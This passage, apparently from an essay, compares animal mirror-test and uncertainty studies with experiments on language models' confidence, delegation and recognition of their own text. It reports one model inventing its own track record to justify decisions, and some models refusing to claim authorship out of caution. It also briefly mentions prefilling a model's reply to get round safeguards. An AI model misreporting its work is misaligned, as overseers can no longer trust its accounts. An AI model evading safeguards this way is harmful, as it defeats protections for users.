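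Epstein and Koerner conclude that an animal can pass if it has learned to touch spots on its body and to use a mirror. They think chimpanzees and children pick up both skills without a teacher. For example, a chimpanzee might happen to look at its reflection while cleaning its teeth, and find that following the image helps it get the food out faster.

Gallup and colleagues object that the experimenters trained the response they were testing for, as if they had taught people the answers to an intelligence test. This is only partly right, because although the experimenters trained the birds to peck at dots on their bodies, the birds had to combine this with what they had learned about mirrors. Their better objection is that pigeons that recognised themselves should use the mirror to preen, and these did not. This amounts to a transfer test, and the pigeons' skill did not extend beyond blue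 dots.

Researchers also dispute whether the pigeon result can be replicated. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, says it has proved impossible. But Epstein and Koerner report that the psychologist Cheney succeeded with all four of his pigeons in 1984. They add that a well-known failure involved only two birds, and that the researchers gave up on training one of them after nearly a year.

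Monkeys pose a greater problem for Epstein's explanation. They groom themselves, touch marks they can see directly on their wrists or bellies, and can learn to use mirrors. In the 1920s, one macaque that saw in a mirror a person making a threatening movement would turn to face them. Monkeys like this seem to have both skills, yet they still don't touch marks on their own faces. Either they need much more practice or passing the test requires something beyond these two skills.

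### Monkeys that learned to link sight and touch

Later experiments suggest that macaques may need to connect what they see in the mirror with what they feel. In 2015, Liang Chang and colleagues sat rhesus monkeys in front of a mirror and shone an irritating laser on their faces. The monkeys got food for touching the spot, so they learned to link the light in the mirror with the feeling on their skin. After thousands of trials, according to de Waal, they also touched dye marks on their faces that they could see only in the mirror.

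De Waal gives this result little weight because the monkeys had so much rewarded practice. He compares the training to teaching a monkey to type a line of Shakespeare. He also notes that the trained monkeys touched marks wherever they saw them, including on walls and on other monkeys, so touching a mark on their own faces may not have meant anything special to them.

In 2017, Chang's group trained monkeys to match what they saw in a mirror with their sense of where their own bodies were (proprioception). The group reported that the monkeys then showed self-recognition spontaneously, according to Liu, Liu and Huang's commentary, *Spontaneous expression of mirror self-recognition in monkeys* (2017). In a later experiment, described in *Neural Evidence of Mirror Self-Recognition in the Secondary Somatosensory Cortex of Macaque*, researchers did not reward the response. For two weeks, they gently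 touched a Japanese macaque and moved her limbs while she sat in front of a mirror. She came to touch a laser spot on parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror, and she also groomed such parts when there was no spot. She was only one animal, and she did get some food to keep her calm, but her grooming is the kind of transfer that the pigeons did not show.

*Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Do Recognize Themselves in the Mirror* (Rajala, Reininger and colleagues, 2010) reports that monkeys with head implants for brain recordings examined themselves in the mirror without training and soon stopped treating the reflection as another monkey. De Waal suggests that the monkeys could feel the implant as well as see it, and that this helped them connect the image with their own bodies. He calls this a "felt mark test", which is easier than the test chimpanzees pass.

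### Cleaner wrasse and marks that look like parasites

The most surprising animal to pass the mark test is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. A wrasse can't touch its own throat, but like many fish it scrapes itself against rocks or sand to remove irritants. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) injected a small, parasite-like brown mark under the throat skin of four fish that were used to mirrors. Three of them scraped their throats, 37 times in all. None did so when the mark was transparent, or when the mark was brown but the mirror was covered.

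De Waal objected that the fish could probably feel the injected mark. The transparent mark showed that feeling alone did not make them scrape, but they might have needed to both feel and see the mark, as with the implanted monkeys. He was also unsure that scraping was a sign of self-inspection, since it is a fixed movement that many fish make.

Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, replied with new fish and more controls:

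| What the fish had and saw | Fish that scraped their throats |
|---|---|
| Transparent mark, with mirror | 0 of 8 |
| Brown mark, mirror covered | 0 of 14 |
| Brown mark, with mirror | 14 of 14 |
| Blue or green mark, with mirror | 0 of 6 |
| Brown mark, facing another marked fish through glass | 0 of 6 |
| Brown mark, seeing a mirror for the first time | 5 of 9 |

Counting the first experiment, 17 of 18 animals passed under the standard procedure. Kohda's group reported that about 40% of 97 chimpanzees passed.

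The best answer to de Waal comes from the fish that faced a marked neighbour. They might have felt their own mark and could see a similar one on the neighbour, but they did not scrape. The researchers also injected some marks about 3 millimetres deep instead of less than 1. Fish with these deeper marks scraped about as often without a mirror as with one, so an irritating mark can make a fish scrape even without a mirror.

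The last row is harder to explain. The two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror ignored their marks, whereas more than half of the inexperienced fish scraped theirs, though about a fifth as often as the experienced fish. Kohda's group note that these fish had two hours with the mirror, four times as long as Gallup's two chimpanzees, and may have learned quickly. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, published in 2025, supports this with evidence that wrasse can recognise themselves without days of practice.

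If they do learn that fast, the control is less useful, because the fish would probably scrape somewhat whether they recognised themselves or simply reacted to the sight of a parasite. The test with marked neighbours is evidence against a simple reaction, but all six fish in it had already passed the mirror test and might have learned to tell a reflection from another fish. It would help to repeat that test with fish that have never seen a mirror.

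### Failures that may not mean absence

The mark test can also easily miss an ability. If Kohda's team had used only blue and green marks, they would have concluded that wrasse fail. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, propose that many of the failures in other species are false negatives too.

An animal might fail the mark test because it doesn't care about a spot of paint. Researchers can check this by also putting a mark where the animal can see it directly. Monkeys often touch such marks, so they have some interest in them. Suarez and Gallup used this control with gorillas in the 1981 study *Self-recognition in chimpanzees and orangutans, but not gorillas*, and the gorillas still failed. Heyes cautions that touching a wrist takes less effort than touching a face, so an animal with only a mild interest might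 touch only the wrist. Other researchers tried to make the mark more interesting by using chocolate paste on marmosets. According to *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?*, the marmosets still did not use the mirror to explore it.

Some species might also avoid looking at the reflection because they treat eye contact as a threat. Gallup and colleagues describe experiments in which two mirrors were set at an angle so that monkeys could not meet their own gaze. The monkeys sometimes reacted less socially, but they did not start inspecting themselves. Fear of eye contact therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason monkeys fail.

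These controls make a false negative less likely for monkeys, but they help less with animals whose bodies and senses are very different from ours. Dogs, for example, rely heavily on smell, and de Waal cites a study in which they sniffed their own urine for longer when it had an added odour than they sniffed either the urine or the odour alone. A whale has no hands to touch a mark with, so researchers have to judge whether it is turning to look. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, tested four belugas. Two behaved as if they were inspecting themselves, and one of these passed one of several mark tests. This result is suggestive at best, because the whale had several attempts and its response is hard to score.

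Rearing may matter as well. Most gorillas have failed the mark test, but *Simian Selves*, a history published in 2026, describes a gorilla named Xebo that passed after growing up among other gorillas in a zoo. If a few members of a species can pass, failure by a small sample is weak evidence of what the species can do.

The mirror test for children differs enough from the test for animals that the results are hard to compare. The psychologist Beulah Amsterdam, who developed the children's test independently of Gallup, had mothers put rouge on their children's noses and encourage them to look in a mirror. Of the children between 20 and 24 months old, 65% passed. Epstein and Koerner point out that the children were awake and could partly see their own noses. In *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants*, Bard, Todd and colleagues observe that developmental psychologists have largely followed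 a different model from Gallup's ever since.

### Degrees of self-recognition

De Waal thinks it is a mistake to sort species into those that pass and those that fail. Complex abilities usually evolve in small steps, and he suggests that self-awareness may develop in layers, like an onion. Robins are at one end of the range, because they keep attacking their reflection in a window. Cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys and grey parrots can use a mirror to find hidden objects, and great apes use it to inspect themselves. He places macaques, and perhaps cleaner wrasse, in the middle, because training or a mark they can feel may bring them closer to what apes do.

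One of his own experiments supports a middle level. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test but do not treat their reflection as a stranger. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. The difference appeared the first time they saw the mirror, so they had not learned it during the experiment.

De Waal is probably right that a pass or fail result hides a lot, but the abilities he lists may not belong on one scale. A parrot that uses a mirror to find food knows something about mirrors but may not recognize itself in one. A capuchin could notice that its reflection is an odd sort of monkey and still be bad at using a mirror to find food. Reporting these abilities separately would be more informative than giving each species a level. Half a century after his experiment, Gallup still held that only great apes,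 specifically chimpanzees and orangutans, had shown convincing self-recognition.

### What a pass might mean

Gallup argues that an animal needs a concept of self to recognise its reflection, because otherwise it would not know who it was looking at. He and his colleagues also expect animals that pass the test to be better at working out what others know or want, because they can use their own experience as a guide. Children begin to show embarrassment and use personal pronouns at around the age when they pass, but so many abilities appear at that age that the timing is weak evidence for a connection.

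Gallup also found that chimpanzees reared in isolation did badly on the test, and he took this to mean that a concept of self develops through contact with others. Epstein and Koerner reply that such animals may be too anxious to learn how a mirror works. Heyes points out that chimpanzees' self-directed behaviour in front of mirrors increases until they are about 15 and then drops sharply, and it seems unlikely that they acquire a concept of self and then lose it as adults. They may just lose interest in mirrors, but then the behaviour is a poor measure of the concept.

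On a second reading, the animal needs only to notice a match between its own movements and the image. When it raises an arm, it feels the arm move and sees the reflection do the same. It can then treat a mark on the image as a mark on its own body. The mark is a public cue, which an onlooker can see more easily than the animal can, so passing the test provides no evidence about whether the animal can monitor its memory or confidence. Capuchins show no clear signs of self-recognition, but they can detect a match between their movements and an image, at least on video, where they distinguish a live picture of themselves from one delayed by a second.

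In 2019, Kohda's group preferred a similar reading, that the wrasse had come to treat the image as part of their own bodies without being self-aware. In 2023, *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* went further and argued that the fish recognise their own faces. By 2025 the group was arguing that the fish have a mental image of themselves and recognise themselves in photographs. A photograph does not move with the fish, so matching movements alone could not explain that recognition. But it would still require only a memory of the fish's own face, which is much less than Gallup means by a concept of self.

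The remaining interpretation is that the animal has learned a response to marks in mirrors. This fits the pigeons well, because they pecked at the kind of dot they had been rewarded for pecking and did nothing else to suggest they recognised themselves. It fits the Japanese macaque less well. She evidently learned something from two weeks of touch in front of a mirror, but nobody had rewarded her for grooming the parts of her body that she could see only in the mirror.

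## Language models that can pass a question to a teammate

A language model can decline a question, so researchers can test it in much the same way as the monkeys. Early studies tested something simpler, whether a model is more confident when it is right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question and then asked it separately whether the answer was true. Steyvers and Peters explain that the probability the model gave to "true" served as its confidence, and that this confidence tended to be more informative in larger models. They also report that for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

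Such results show that a model's output contains information about its accuracy, but they do not show that the model uses this information to do anything, which Hampton's third criterion requires.

Errors can also be predictable for reasons that have little to do with the model's own state. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, point out that a question's topic may be enough to predict them. On one common dataset, a small Llama model's accuracy tended towards 0% or 100% depending on the topic, so anyone who knew the topic could predict many of its mistakes. Another dataset, SelfAware, tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions, such as whether they like going to the mountains. The correct response is the same for every model, regardless of what it knows. Seo and colleagues therefore think the dataset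 tests reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge.

### The Delegate Game

Christopher Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, borrowed the option to decline from animal research and turned it into a game. He presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The Delegate Game works like this:

1. The model answers every question in an ordinary test. Ackerman records its answers and, for models that provide them, the probabilities it gave to the options.
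2. In a new prompt, he shows the model a record of 50 other questions. The record includes the model's own answers, without saying whether they were right, and shows which questions an imaginary teammate got right.
3. He then gives the model a question from the first test. It can answer or pass the question to the teammate, and its goal is for the team to get as many right as possible.

The ordinary test serves the same purpose as the forced trials in animal experiments. Because a model starts afresh with each prompt, Ackerman could also compare each decision with the model's earlier answer to the same question. The comparison is imperfect because models gave a different answer the second time on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer.

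The teammate is meant to make the model rely less on what it learned from human text about which questions are hard. Ackerman also tried a version without a teammate, in which the model gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and could pass. In that version, models' decisions depended more on how hard they thought people would find the question than they did with a teammate. When he asked models how confident they were, their replies also followed outward signs of difficulty more closely than their decisions in the Delegate Game did.

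Ackerman tested 17 model configurations from six companies. Some models appear twice, once answering directly and once writing out their reasoning first in a "thinking" mode. The oldest was Claude 3 Sonnet, from February 2024, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025.

He used 447 science questions from GPQA and 500 obscure factual questions from SimpleQA, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version, which made four question sets. The models' average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice and from 9% to 42% on short answers, so all of them had plenty of questions worth passing to a teammate.

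### Two ways to play ten questions

Suppose two copies of a model each answer ten questions with a teammate who has a 60% chance of getting any question right. One copy passes the teammate every question that looks hard, while the other passes every question for which its confidence in its own answer is below 60%.

| Question | How it looks | Confidence | First answer | Copy that goes by looks | Copy that goes by confidence |
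|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | 95% | Right | Answers | Answers |
| 2 | Easy | 90% | Right | Answers | Answers |
| 3 | Easy | 85% | Right | Answers | Answers |
| 4 | Easy | 55% | Right | Answers | Passes |
| 5 | Easy | 40% | Wrong | Answers | Passes |
| 6 | Hard | 90% | Right | Passes | Answers |
| 7 | Hard | 70% | Wrong | Passes | Answers |
| 8 | Hard | 40% | Wrong | Passes | Passes |
| 9 | Hard | 35% | Wrong | Passes | Passes |
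| 10 | Hard | 30% | Wrong | Passes | Passes |

If the copies stick to their first answers, each answers five questions and gets four right. The teammate gets three of the other five right on average, so both teams score 7 out of 10. Alone, the model would score 5 and the teammate 6. The correlation between answering and having been right the first time is also 0.6 for both copies. We therefore can't tell from the team's score or the correlation which copy is using its own confidence.

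We can tell them apart with a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third explains. Let *a* be the correlation between answering and being right, *b* the correlation between answering and the question looking easy, and *c* the correlation between being right and the question looking easy. The partial correlation is (*a* − *bc*) / √((1 − *b*²)(1 − *c*²)).

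Here, *a* and *c* are both 0.6. For the copy that goes by confidence, *b* is only 0.2, so the partial correlation is 0.48/0.78, or about 0.61. Looks explain almost none of its success. For the copy that goes by looks, *b* is 1 and the top of the formula is zero. (So is the bottom, because once we know how a question looks, there is nothing left to explain about that copy's decisions.)

This only works for cues the researcher has measured. If nobody had recorded how the questions looked, the copy that relied on their appearance would have kept its correlation of 0.6 and appeared to have just as much self-knowledge.

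Ackerman controlled for each question's subject, its length and the share of its characters that were not letters. He also controlled for experts' difficulty ratings on the science questions and for the type of answer required, such as a number, on the factual ones. When a model's probabilities were available, he also asked the model what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right.

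That last control is especially useful because it can capture cues that Ackerman did not think of. If something about a question makes it look hard to the model, the model's guess about what other people know should reflect it. But the control may remove too much, because a model might judge what other people know partly by what it knows itself, and some real self-knowledge would then count as a public cue.

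### What the models' decisions depended on

Many models were more likely to answer questions they had got right the first time, even after Ackerman controlled for these cues. The effect was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any question set was about 0.3, so earlier correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation the cues left unexplained. Few models showed the effect on all four sets. Newer models generally did better, but the trend was not quite significant on the multiple-choice factual questions.

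Correctness is a rough measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong or make a lucky guess. For models that provided probabilities, Ackerman also measured uncertainty by the entropy of their first answers to the multiple-choice questions. The partial correlations between this entropy and the decision to answer or pass reached nearly 0.5. Most of these models were more likely to pass when their first answer had been uncertain.

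But outward signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Models also misused these signs. Nearly 30% of the signs that significantly predicted passing were associated with better performance. For example, several models tended to pass on factual questions that asked for a number, although they had done better than average on them.

An animal that lost food by following a misleading cue would have a chance to learn not to follow it. These models had no such chance during the game because they received no feedback on their own answers. Their mistakes fit the suggestion that models reproduce human doubt, since people may well find exact figures hard to remember. Such mistakes cannot explain why the models also tended to pass on questions they had got wrong, because following a misleading cue would weaken that tendency.

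Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 points on the short-answer factual ones. As the ten-question example shows, this gain alone doesn't establish that it used a private signal. A model could also have such a signal but fail to beat the better member because it passes too rarely. OpenAI's models usually passed too rarely, while Grok 3, from xAI, passed too often. Almost all the models passed more often when the teammate was better, so they had understood that the teammate's ability mattered.

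The models' explanations were a poor guide to their decisions. When Ackerman let Claude Opus 4.1 explain itself, it tracked the teammate's record fairly well but made up its own record. It gave itself 11 out of 50 in one explanation and 32 out of 50 in another, and seemed to adjust the number to suit the decision it was about to make.

### The four candidate mechanisms again

The statistical controls make environmental cues, one of the alternative explanations on Hampton's checklist, less likely but cannot rule them out. Ackerman acknowledges that companies may also have taught some models which types of question they are bad at. He thinks this is unlikely to fully explain the results, because models from several companies succeeded, even on obscure facts that nobody would have prepared them for.

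A stricter test would look for privileged access by checking whether a second model with the same questions and record could predict the first model's errors just as well. The second model could use any public cue, including ones nobody had listed.

Behavioural cues are less of a problem than with monkeys, because a model that has to reply immediately has no earlier behaviour of its own to notice. In thinking mode, a model could pass a question because of doubts in its written reasoning, but anyone else who read that reasoning could see the same doubts. The thinking modes seemed to do worse. These models had usually put nearly all the probability on one option by the time they answered, so Ackerman had little variation in uncertainty to compare with their decisions.

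Response competition is a more serious possibility, because in the main version of the game the model chooses among the answers and the option to pass at the same time. Suppose passing always has a probability of 30% and four answers share the other 70%. If one answer gets 97% of that share, its probability is 68%, and the model gives that answer. If the four answers are equally likely, each has a probability of only 17.5%, and the model passes. The model would pass whenever its answers were uncertain, even though it never assessed that uncertainty. This could produce a correlation between passing and entropy like the one Ackerman found.

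He therefore ran another version with some of the models that had done well. The model first chose only whether to answer or pass. If it chose to answer, he showed it the question again and asked for its answer. Most of these models still tended to pass when their original answers had been uncertain, but the effect was smaller. Response competition may have caused some of the original effect, or the awkward two-step format may have confused the models.

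The models could see the whole question when they decided whether to pass it on, whereas Hampton's monkeys chose before the test appeared. The closest comparison is with the monkeys that could see the test pictures but could not select one until they accepted the test.

The four question sets also serve as a rough test of transfer. An ability to monitor one's own knowledge should help with both science and trivia, but most models did not show it reliably across the sets. The results are good evidence that some models have a weak private signal and sometimes use it, but they are much less convincing evidence of a general ability.

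### The Second Chance Game

Ackerman's other game tests whether a model can anticipate which answer it would give, rather than whether that answer would be right. These abilities can be separate in people, who can feel sure they know a name without being able to say it. Ackerman shows the model a multiple-choice or short-answer question from the first test, tells it that its previous answer was wrong without showing it that answer, and asks for a different one. He says the answer was wrong even when it was right. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and choose something else.

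Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt is different. As a control, Ackerman told them that their previous answer had been "lost in transmission" and asked them to choose again. He scored each model by how much more often it changed its answers in the game than in this neutral version, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model changed 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, it would score (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.375.

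Many models changed their answers more often in the game than in the control, but even the best changed them only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman then considered three ways a model could raise its score without anticipating its answer. He tested these three explanations on multiple-choice questions, using the models that provided probabilities.

Every model with a raised score did better than chance on the questions it had originally got wrong, which it should not have done if it were choosing at random.

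When a model changes its answer, it might deliberately choose something implausible, in which case it should rarely pick the option it had originally ranked second. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the project, found that when GPT-4.1 changed its answer, it picked its original second choice 57% of the time on the science questions and 71% on the factual ones. Choosing at random among the other three options would give 33%.

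Or the model might make its choice noisier, which should spread its probabilities more evenly. This did happen with Grok 3, Qwen 3 and some Gemini models, but the probabilities of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o became less even than in the first test, so added noise cannot explain the success of those two models.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all these checks on both the science and the factual questions. One version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite passed them only on the science questions. All three models that passed on both sets are from OpenAI, which suggests to Ackerman that something in post-training matters as well as size.

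These checks do not rule out another explanation. A model told that its answer was wrong could assume that it had picked the most tempting option, and avoid that one. It would then often move to its second choice, and its answers need not become noisier. The tempting option would be a public cue, because another model could often guess it too. Showing the same questions to a second model and asking it to avoid the first model's answer would help to test this explanation.

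The models also changed their answers more often when their first answer had been uncertain. If people can anticipate their answer, we should expect the opposite pattern, because they should find it easiest to avoid an answer when they are sure what it would be. The instruction to choose differently may only have been strong enough to overturn close decisions.

Grok 3 shows how separate these abilities can be. In the Delegate Game, it sometimes passed a short-answer question to its teammate and then volunteered what it would have said. These answers often matched the ones it had given in the first test, especially when it had originally been confident. Yet on the same sets of questions, it failed entirely at the Second Chance Game, where it needed to use its likely answer to choose a different one.

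### Other systems with an option to decline

Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025), in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, followed the original dolphin experiment more closely. They tested vision-language models, which take both images and text, and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Each system could either try to tell two stimuli apart or decline to choose. It received a reward for a right answer and a punishment for a wrong one. The researchers measured whether it declined more often as the stimuli became more similar. In a one-page conference abstract, they report "some limited evidence" that the systems monitor their uncertainty.

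This design has the same weaknesses as Natua's task, since similarity is a public cue. The associative account is particularly hard to rule out for the reinforcement-learning agents, because they are designed to learn which actions earn rewards. A transfer test with new stimuli would make the experiment more informative.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a much larger role for confidence than Ackerman had. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and later repeated them with a fifth option to decline. As a predictor of whether the model would decline, its confidence in its original answer had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. Three other models gave similar results.

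The studies differ in ways that could explain this. Kumaran and colleagues did not include a model's guess about how many people would know the answer, which was one of Ackerman's most important cues. Their questions also made it easier for confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, "Golden Gate" was one of the options for who had won an engineering award. The researchers also told the models that it was better to be safe than sorry and that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

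GPT-4o was cautious, answering only 434 of the 1,000 questions. It got 69% of those right, up from 64% (637 questions) when it had to answer everything. If it had known which 637 it would get right, it could have answered 434 without a mistake. Confidence was the best of the predictors, but the model was far from making the best use of what it knew.

Response competition is possible here too, because declining was one of the numbered options. Kumaran and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it isn't the full explanation. First, they asked each model to state its confidence in a separate prompt, and the stated confidence helped predict declining even after they accounted for the model's answer probabilities. That is suggestive, but two imperfect measures of the same uncertainty often predict better than one. Second, they made one model decline more or less often by altering its activations.

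### Later models and the gap between knowing and doing

In *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of 16 models, a model can act on its uncertainty by declining a question, choosing an easier one, using a tool such as a calculator, or betting between 1 and 10 points on its answer. It gains the points it bet if it is right and loses them if it is wrong, so it should bet 10 whenever it is more likely right than wrong and 1 otherwise. Wang interprets the results as showing that models know something about their strengths but fail to act on it.

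One of Wang's main measures compares how many questions a model gets right when it is betting with how many it gets right in ordinary conversation. Neither number measures confidence, so the comparison does not show the overconfidence he suggests. His better evidence comes from tasks that combine two subjects, where every model's average confidence was above 73% and its accuracy was below 54%.

Wang then gave the models practical tasks whose parts called for different skills, and counted how often they went ahead in a subject they were weak at and got it wrong. This happened 60% of the time. Telling the models their own scores in each subject made no difference. Telling them how to use the scores reduced the rate to 51%, and having a separate program decide whether they should go ahead reduced it to 14%.

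The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model cannot make a confident mistake on a task the program has handed to someone else. The model would have correctly completed about 39% of the tasks the program handed over. When Wang assumed that whoever received the tasks would get about half of them right, overall success rose from 37% to 48%.

The experiment also tests a different ability from the Delegate Game. A record of scores by subject is public, so an onlooker could use it to decide which tasks to hand over. The models' failure to do so shows that they made poor use of available information about themselves, but it does not show whether they had a private signal. Liu and colleagues describe other research in which models, unlike people, struggled to revise their confidence after seeing how they had done.

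Only one of Wang's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was a leading company's proprietary model, and it dates from 2025. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After each answer, the model could keep or withdraw it, and could bet on it or not, much like the monkeys that bet on their memories. Cacioli measured how much more often each model withdrew wrong answers than right ones:

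| Model | Extra withdrawals of wrong answers, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −1 |

Not all newer models do well at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept nearly all its answers, although it was one of the more accurate models. DeepSeek R1 made the opposite mistake. It got almost every question right on four of the tasks but then withdrew more than 90% of its answers.

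The differences in the table are larger than the effects in the Delegate Game, but we can't compare them directly. Cacioli's measure does not adjust for how hard the questions look, so a model could score well by withdrawing its answers to hard-looking questions. The model also decides whether to withdraw an answer after giving it, so it might detect an error by rereading the answer. A second model reading the same answer might detect the error too.

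In another task, models chose in advance whether to answer for full credit, take a hint for half credit or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli takes as a sign that it can monitor its answers afterwards without regulating its behaviour in advance. But it scored 0.91 out of 1, so it was right about nine times in ten. A hint that halves the reward is worth taking only if the model thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right, so there were few questions on which Sonnet should have taken one. Across the 20 models, how often they answered directly correlated only weakly (0.17) with how well they withdrew wrong answers, but 20 models are too few to show that the two abilities are independent.

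The models failed most clearly on six deliberately misleading questions. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, kept every answer and bet on every one.

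## Whether language models recognise their own text

A language model's closest equivalent to a visible body is the text it has written. A researcher could adapt the mirror test by inserting an odd sentence into one of the model's earlier replies and checking whether the model reacts. The comparison is imperfect because a chat model can usually tell from the conversation format which replies are its own, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had to work out whose face was in the mirror.

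When a person sends a message, the chat program gives the model the whole conversation so far, with each message labelled as system (the developer's instructions), user (the person's messages) or assistant (the model's replies). Post-training teaches the model to treat assistant messages as its own, so it can identify its text from the label alone. A model that comments on an out-of-place sentence in its reply may have detected only that the sentence doesn't sound like the rest. Developers may also have trained it to detect inserted text, because people try to get round a model's safeguards by writing the beginning of its reply for it. The training text also includes descriptions of the mirror test, from which the model could have learned how it is supposed to react.

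The message label alone can be enough to make a model identify a text as its own, even if the model did not write it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in an assistant, user or system message and asked 25 models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you", meaning the model, with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 when it was in a user or system message.

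Only seven of the 25 models claimed their own messages in this way. In 13 models, including all seven, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. Li and colleagues then edited the activations of six of the seven. When they replaced a few components of the assistant version with those of the user version, the models stopped claiming the text. The opposite edit made them claim user messages more often, though in some cases only slightly.

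The edits also affected a guessing game in which nobody asked about authorship. In one message, the writer announced that they had chosen the secret number. The model had to reply "Go ahead" if the message was its own and guess the number if it was the user's. Whenever a model could play the game properly, at least one of the edits shifted its role as predicted. These models use the information that a message is theirs, but they get it from a label that any outside observer could also read. Researchers therefore have to remove the label to test whether a model recognises its own writing.

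### Telling one's own writing from someone else's

Most studies test whether a model recognises its own text by showing it a text in a user message, in a fresh conversation, and asking whether it wrote the text. The model has no memory of writing anything. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *AwarenessBench* that people scored 100% in a pilot of one such test, but a person may remember what they wrote.

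The first results conflicted. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and some other models could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models, and that they tended to prefer their own. In the same year, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues tested ten models in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, using a method based on banks' security questions. Models wrote questions meant to identify them, and later had to pick out their own answer from a set. None did so consistently, and they tended to choose the answer that seemed best, regardless of its source.

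In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2025), Ackerman and Nina Panickssery looked for cues that could explain why a model appears to recognise its own text. They showed a small chat model pairs of texts, one of which it had written. Its texts were usually longer than the human-written ones, and it tended to pick the longer text. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could mostly no longer tell its own from other chat models', but it still picked its own over a person's in about 66 to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

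The base version of the same model failed. Its answers also depended on the length of the texts, but it wrongly attributed the longer ones to someone else. The chat model linked length to authorship correctly, so its use of length may reflect some knowledge of how it writes.

Ackerman and Panickssery also compared the chat model with another model, which few later studies have done. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet similar pairs of texts and asked which one an AI had written. Sonnet did better than the chat model on one of the four sets of texts, about as well on two, and worse on the last. So on three of the four sets, the chat model had no advantage over another model that knew what AI writing looks like.

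### Why "always say no" scores 90%

Ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, did much worse in a study by Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), *Know Thyself?* Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Each then read all 1,000 texts of a given length and chose the author of each from a list of the ten models. They were right 10.3% of the time at one length and 10.9% at the other, when guessing would give 10%. (The paper's introduction gives the higher figure for the long texts and its results section gives it for the short ones, but neither figure is clearly better than guessing.)

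The guesses were heavily skewed towards GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts but were named in 94.0% of the guesses for short texts and 97.7% for long ones. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with these two families.

Naming the author of a text is harder than recognising one's own writing, because a model could recognise its own style and still confuse the other nine models. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked each model whether it had written each text. Each model had written only 100 of the 1,000 texts, so answering "no" every time, without reading them, would score 90%. The models averaged 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, both below that baseline.

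Accuracy is a poor measure of self-recognition when most of the texts belong to someone else. Suppose a model claims 70 of its own 100 texts and 180 of the other 900. It gets 70 + 720 = 790 right, or 79%, whereas always saying "no" would score 90%. Yet it claims 70% of its own texts and only 20% of the others, so it can tell them apart to some extent.

F1 is a better measure because it is high only if a model claims most of its own texts and few of the others. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of claimed texts that are the model's and *R* is the share of its own texts that it claims. The model in the example scores 40%, while a model that claims every text scores 18%. All the real models scored below 30%, so any ability they had was weak.

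Some models may also have been too cautious to claim text they recognised. GPT-5, Grok 4 and the DeepSeek and Qwen models almost never claimed to have written a text. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it would be unwise to claim authorship without being certain. Similarly, a monkey that recognises itself can fail the mirror test because it doesn't care about a spot of paint. Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models not to claim such abilities.

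### Claiming the better text

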